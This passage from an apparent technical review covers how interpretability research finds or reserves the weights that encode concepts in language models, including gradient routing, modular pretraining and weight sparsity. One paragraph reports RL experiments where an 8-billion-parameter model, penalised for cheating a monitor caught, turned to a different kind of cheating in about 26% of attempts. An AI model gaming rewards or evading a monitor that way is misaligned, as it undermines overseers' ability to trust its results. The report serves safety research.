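If overlap reflects what concepts have in common, it should be higher for related concepts. Languages are a good test because linguists already know which ones are related. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, searched three models for the neurons behind 12 languages. They calculated how often each neuron is active in each language, scaled these frequencies to add up to 1 and took their entropy, which is low if the neuron is active mostly in a few languages. A neuron equally active in all 12 has an entropy of ln 12 = 2.48, while one equally active in Slovak and Slovenian and inactive in the rest has ln 2 = 0.69. They kept the neurons with low entropy and assigned each one to every language in which it was active often enough.

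With this rule, related languages such as Slovak and Slovenian, or Latvian and Lithuanian, overlap moderately in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the selected neurons are in the upper layers, so two languages could share some of them just because both sets are concentrated there. Training only a language's own neurons raised the average score on tasks in the 12 languages from 29.6 to 33.0 and preserved the model's general abilities, while training equally many random neurons raised the score only to 29.9. The selected neurons are therefore useful places to add knowledge of a language, but this result doesn't show that the shared ones have the same function in both languages.

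Selecting neurons by activity may also pick out ones that don't matter much. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) applied masks to language-specific neurons for Yami, an Austronesian language spoken in Taiwan, in nine models. These masks had no demonstrated advantage over random masks, although the models' activations grouped Yami with other Austronesian and low-resource languages. Sets like these could overlap because the languages produce similar activations, even if the languages don't depend on any shared weights.

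Subnetworks found for the same concept also vary in how much they overlap. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each of four tasks, for example by changing the grammar or the number of people in a sentence. They found a circuit of connections for each version and tested whether it also reproduced the model's behaviour on another version.

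| Result for a pair of versions | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other version | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works on the other version | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other version | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap index hardly differs between pairs of circuits that transfer in both directions and pairs that transfer in only one, so it is a poor substitute for testing what the circuits do. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object listed reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object.

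Averaging over a concept's examples can hide differences between the subnetworks used for different kinds of text. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the search returned one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that worked about as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. A "volcano" subnetwork could combine weights for geology with weights for travel writing, and its overlap with "earthquake" would then depend on the mix of examples. Comparing subnetworks from different kinds of text about the same concept first would show how much variation to expect.

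### What a shared weight can mean

Even a reliable overlap has several possible explanations, which predict different results in further tests.

| Reason for the overlap | Expected effect of removing the shared weights | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the search | Little more damage than removing matched random weights | Random word lists or an untrained model give the same overlap, or another search method gives a different one |
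| General machinery | Damage to nearly all concepts and to ordinary text | The weights also appear in the subnetworks of unrelated concepts |
| Common sub-skill | Damage to both concepts and to others that need the skill, but not to unrelated ones | The weights' contribution on one concept's text still works when inserted into text about the other |
| Superposition | Damage to both concepts, although they need no skill in common | Subtracting one concept's direction harms only that concept |

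Cross-removal of the shared weights can identify general-purpose weights, provided the table includes unrelated concepts. It can't reliably distinguish a common sub-skill from superposition, because both can damage the same two concepts. In the invented table, removing the weights for either volcanoes or earthquakes damages the other concept more than it damages Roman history. Shared knowledge of geology would explain that, but so would two unrelated functions that happen to use the same weights.

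Subtracting a direction distinguishes between these explanations. If the concepts are in superposition, it can harm one without harming the other, as with the two facts in the 2 × 2 matrix. If those facts instead had the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), both would use component A, with outputs of (4, 4) and (8, 8), and no change to the matrix could reduce one output to zero without doing the same to the other. Real concepts may lie between these extremes, with directions that are neither the same nor at right angles.

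All six of Li and Subramani's tasks share 17 parts of Llama-3.2-3B: three attention heads and 14 MLP blocks. Two of the heads illustrate what such shared weights might do. One mostly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text in every task, which suggests general machinery. Another attends to the tokens that carry the problem, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the task with names. This looks more like a sub-skill that many tasks need. The MLP blocks are large enough to contain both general machinery and many functions in superposition.

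The link between code and mathematics is a good candidate for the subtraction test. Han and colleagues also found that the two share more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning, so they plausibly rely on a common skill. If subtracting the directions for code from the shared neurons left mathematics intact, superposition would be the better explanation. If mathematics also failed while other abilities survived, the case for a common skill would be much stronger.

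## Training a model so that a concept has its own weights

A search for a subnetwork begins after training, when a concept's weights may already serve many other concepts. The alternative is to decide during training which weights each concept may change. Ordinary training adds up the per-concept gradients *g*_c and lets their sum change every weight. If each concept also has a mask *m*_c, the training step becomes

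change in θ = −η Σ_c *m*_c ⊙ *g*_c

where η is a small step size. If a weight has a 0 in a concept's mask, that concept's loss can't change it, so the researcher knows in advance where the concept is supposed to be.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed this idea for labelled data. Their method for removing a concept has three steps:

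1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the text. On chosen words in texts about the concept, lower the learning rate of the original weights in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair the damage.

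Routing changes only the backward pass. The original weights still help to predict text about the concept, but they learn little or nothing from it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in layers 6 to 18, training on the token "California" could change only the weights that write to a single number in the activation. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not applied this restriction to them. Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California.

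They then removed the topic of forests, trees and woodlands from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned it. They compared routing with filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. Routing removed the topic more thoroughly when some of the stories that mentioned it had no label. When all of them were labelled, filtering made the topic hardest to relearn. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

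In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not selective by itself. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on web text. Most of the difference remained when the 20 tokens were excluded from the measurement, so the neurons had learned about more than those tokens. But the removal was far from complete, since an increase of 0.18 means that the correct tokens kept about 83% of their original probability.

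### Why missing labels do limited harm

Suppose a concept's logit is the sum of a reserved weight *r* and an ordinary weight *o*, both starting at zero. Labelled examples change only *r*, and unlabelled examples change both equally. If a share *f* of the examples has labels, evenly mixed with the rest, *o* ends up with

(1 − *f*) / (2 − *f*)

of the logit. With half the examples labelled, that is a third. If training raises the logit to 3, a probability of 95%, then deleting *r* leaves a logit of 1, or 73%. With 90% labelled, it leaves 0.27, or 57%. Filtering would discard the labelled examples, but the unlabelled ones could still bring the logit to 3 with enough training.

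In a real network, the gradients of a neuron's output weights grow with its activity, so a reserved neuron that already responds strongly to the concept also learns more from unlabelled text about it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found direct evidence for it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with routing, then computed its gradients without any masks. Text about the concept produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights, relative to the size of those weights, than other text did.

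### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations, which alters the gradients reaching all earlier layers and still lets text about the concept change the last matrix of an MLP layer. Shilov and colleagues instead used selective gradient masking, which computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero when the text is about the concept.

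| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the concept | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

The second row teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later should do less general damage.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They measured leakage into the ordinary weights by estimating how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match the routed model's Spanish loss after deletion. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the routed model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much as an ordinary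 model learns from 965,000, or 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the labels missing, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, the method slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the labels missing, the final English loss was about what a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

A more realistic test used Wikipedia, a 254-million-parameter model and labels from an automatic classifier. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The test compared the routed model with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and earth science. At the same loss on other topics, the routed model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute.

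The model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover the biology loss of a model trained on everything, compared with 350 for the strictly filtered model, 325 for the weakly filtered one, and only 50 for a model edited with RMU after training. The small lead over the weak filter may reflect a slightly worse model overall, because the two relearned biology at similar speeds in the later stages once Shilov and colleagues matched their general performance. The much larger lead over RMU is better evidence that it helps to separate a concept before the model learns it.

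### One module per domain

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several domains at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each domain to every MLP layer. On text from a domain, the model uses the ordinary weights together with that domain's module. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the ordinary weights. On general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the ordinary weights learn to work with or without it.

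They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They express performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training compute that an ordinary model had used when it reached the same loss. The ratio stays above zero even if a topic is removed perfectly, because predicting text about viruses depends largely on knowing general English. In a smaller test on children's stories, models that had never seen one of the topics still had a ratio of 0.65 on it.

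With complete labels, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both the domains it kept and those it removed. So were those of a simpler method that trains a model on general text only, freezes it and then trains a LoRA adapter for each domain. Separation therefore doesn't require routing when the labels are good. Routing helped when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. The ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapter method, which treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM's modules also worked well together, whereas using several adapters at once made the model worse.

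The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering, though there was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM needs about as much training compute as one ordinary model, while five filtered models with different combinations of domains need five times as much. In the stories, GRAM also separated 20 topics, although removal was somewhat less complete. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives later training, such as training to follow instructions.

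Incomplete labels do less harm than inconsistent ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserves neurons for individual texts that occur repeatedly in the training data, and each repetition has to use the same neurons. Isolation became less effective when the labels that match repetitions to neurons were 50% noise.

Routing can also be applied to a model that is already trained. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to models with up to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models with reinforcement learning. One set was meant to absorb reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor that labelled the data recognised only one of several kinds of cheating. Penalising what it caught led the 8-billion-parameter model to cheat in another way in about 26% of attempts. With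 routing, deleting the neurons meant to absorb reward hacking reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero. Ward and colleagues also applied a version of the method to a 32-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on recorded examples.

### Reserving a dimension

Gradient routing controls which weights training can update. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) instead controls where a concept appears in the activations, which determines the weights that handle it. Fraser and Wielopolski tested this on small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input was a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, which the network compressed into a vector **z** with four or five components and length 1.

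They reserved the first number for red by adding three kinds of loss to the reconstruction error:

- An anchor loss, 1 − *z*₁, pulls examples labelled "red" towards the vector (1, 0, 0, …).
- A separation loss averages (**z**·**z**′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples. It is 0.37 for a cosine similarity of 0.99 but only 0.00003 for 0.9, so it pushes apart only vectors that are nearly the same.
- Repulsion losses, including *z*₁², push all examples away from the reserved dimension. Only the labelled examples also have the anchor loss to pull them back.

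About 83 of the 96,064 examples (0.09%) had a "red" label. To remove red, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed all the weights that write to or read from the first dimension. The table shows the increase in mean squared error.

| Colour | Without repulsion | With repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of 1/3, so the network reconstructs red no better than a random guess. Without repulsion, the deletion also destroyed cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, so it probably occupied the negative end of the same dimension. A dimension that reliably represents one concept can therefore also represent another.

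These are the best results from 60 training runs per design, and deletion was considerably more selective in some runs than in others. The method may be much harder to apply to a language model. A transformer adds each block's output to the existing activation, so information could bypass a dimension reserved in only one layer. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that concepts in language may also need a larger share of labelled examples.

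### Separating concepts at the output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate concepts at a much larger scale, but only at the end of the network. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has a concept module between the last block and the matrix that produces the logits. The module writes the final activation **h** as

**h** = Σ_i *k*_i**K**_i + **u** + **ε**

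where *k*_i is the activity of named concept *i*, between 0 and 1, and **K**_i is its direction. The vector **u** is a similar sum over concepts without names, and **ε** is whatever remains. Since the logits are a linear function of **h**, each concept's contribution is exact. If a concept has an activity of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 2.5 with a token's output weights, it adds 2 to that token's logit.

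The names come from an automatic system that assigned 33,732 labels to passages of training text. A concept loss trains the model to predict a passage's labels. It uses the probability that a concept appears at least once among the passage's masked tokens, which are the ones the model has to fill in. This probability is 1 − Π(1 − *k*_i), where *k*_i is the concept's activity at masked token i. For example, activities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three masked tokens give a probability of 0.64. The labels are of mixed quality. When people saw only the words most associated with a concept, 55% of their responses rated those words as forming a recognisable concept.

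The sum equals **h** exactly, even if the named directions are meaningless, because **ε** is defined as the difference between **h** and the other two terms. Deleting **K**_i from the module wouldn't remove the concept, because **ε** would grow by *k*_i**K**_i and leave **h** unchanged. To remove the concept's contribution, a researcher has to subtract *k*_i**K**_i while holding **ε** fixed. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop parts of **ε** during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

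The module contains only 4% of the model's parameters. The weights in the blocks before it compute all the concepts together, and subtracting a concept at the end does not change them. However, the concept loss has a separate term for each named concept, so it could supply the per-concept gradients needed to search the blocks for each concept's weights.

In scaling experiments, adding the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

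### Forcing most weights to zero

Training a model to have sparse weights does not require naming any concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

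To measure the effect of sparsity, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. They learned a mask for each task and replaced everything outside it with its average activity. Among models with the same overall loss, circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

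The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Even in this small circuit, the four main parts have 41 connections in total, so most of them serve something else.

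In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a describable role. They deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. For the rule to pass on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to reliably recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero MLP weights had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero MLP weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that passes.

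Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Choosing an approach

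| Approach | When to name the concept | Labels | Loss of performance | Where the concept can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Before the training that teaches it | Many can be missing | Equivalent to about 5% of compute in the Wikipedia test | Ordinary weights, mainly through unlabelled text |
| Concept anchoring | Before training | Under 0.1% of examples in the colour test | Almost none in the colour test | Other dimensions, and other concepts can enter the reserved one |
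| Additive concept module | Before training | Automatic labels for whole passages | Small in scaling tests | Unnamed concepts, the remainder and all earlier blocks |
| Weight sparsity | After training | None for training, but examples for each search | 100 to 1,000 times more compute for similar ability | Any weight, because none are reserved |

Gradient routing has the best evidence in language models for isolating a few broad concepts known in advance. It is less suitable for thousands of narrow concepts. Giving each of Zheng and Shani's 9,061 concepts its own mask would require separating their gradients at every training step, even though many of them share words. Weight sparsity is more useful when researchers don't yet know which concepts they want to study.

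### Testing search methods on these models

Researchers can also use a routed model to test the search methods described earlier. Before deleting the reserved weights, they can check whether a search finds those weights, as with the personal details that Boglioni and colleagues planted.

Such a test is fair only if the reserved weights don't stand out for other reasons. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to look for traces of the masks in the distribution of the weights, and it did little better than guessing (F1 of 0.485 versus 0.438). GRAM's modules are separate blocks that receive text from only a few sources, so a search might find them even if it couldn't locate a concept among ordinary weights.

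The reserved weights may also not hold everything the model learned about the concept. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, the ordinary weights were trained on about half the batches of domain text, so they could hold some knowledge of virology. A researcher should first delete the reserved weights and compare the resulting model with one that was never trained on the concept. If the routed model still does better, a search that also selects ordinary weights isn't necessarily wrong.

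Weight-sparse models provide a different kind of reference, since their circuits can be small enough to check by hand. Gao and colleagues worked out that one circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. They predicted that long lists would weaken this signal, and the complete model did close long nested lists incorrectly. But they found their circuits with a learned mask, so if another mask method found the same circuits, that would be weaker evidence that the method works than if it recovered a location chosen before training.

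A search that passes these tests may still fail on an ordinary model. Routing concentrates a concept in a few weights and, in selective gradient masking, trains the rest of the model to work without them. It also makes the concept's gradients unusually large in the reserved weights, which is what a gradient score measures. Ordinary training isn't designed to do any of this, so a concept may not be confined to a small set of weights. A search method should therefore at least succeed on a routed model, and failure there is strong evidence against it.

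Researchers could make the test gradually harder by removing labels. In the two-weight example, labelling 50% of the examples instead of 100% moves a third of the concept into the ordinary weight. A search that works only when nearly every example is labelled would probably miss a concept that training had spread through the whole model.
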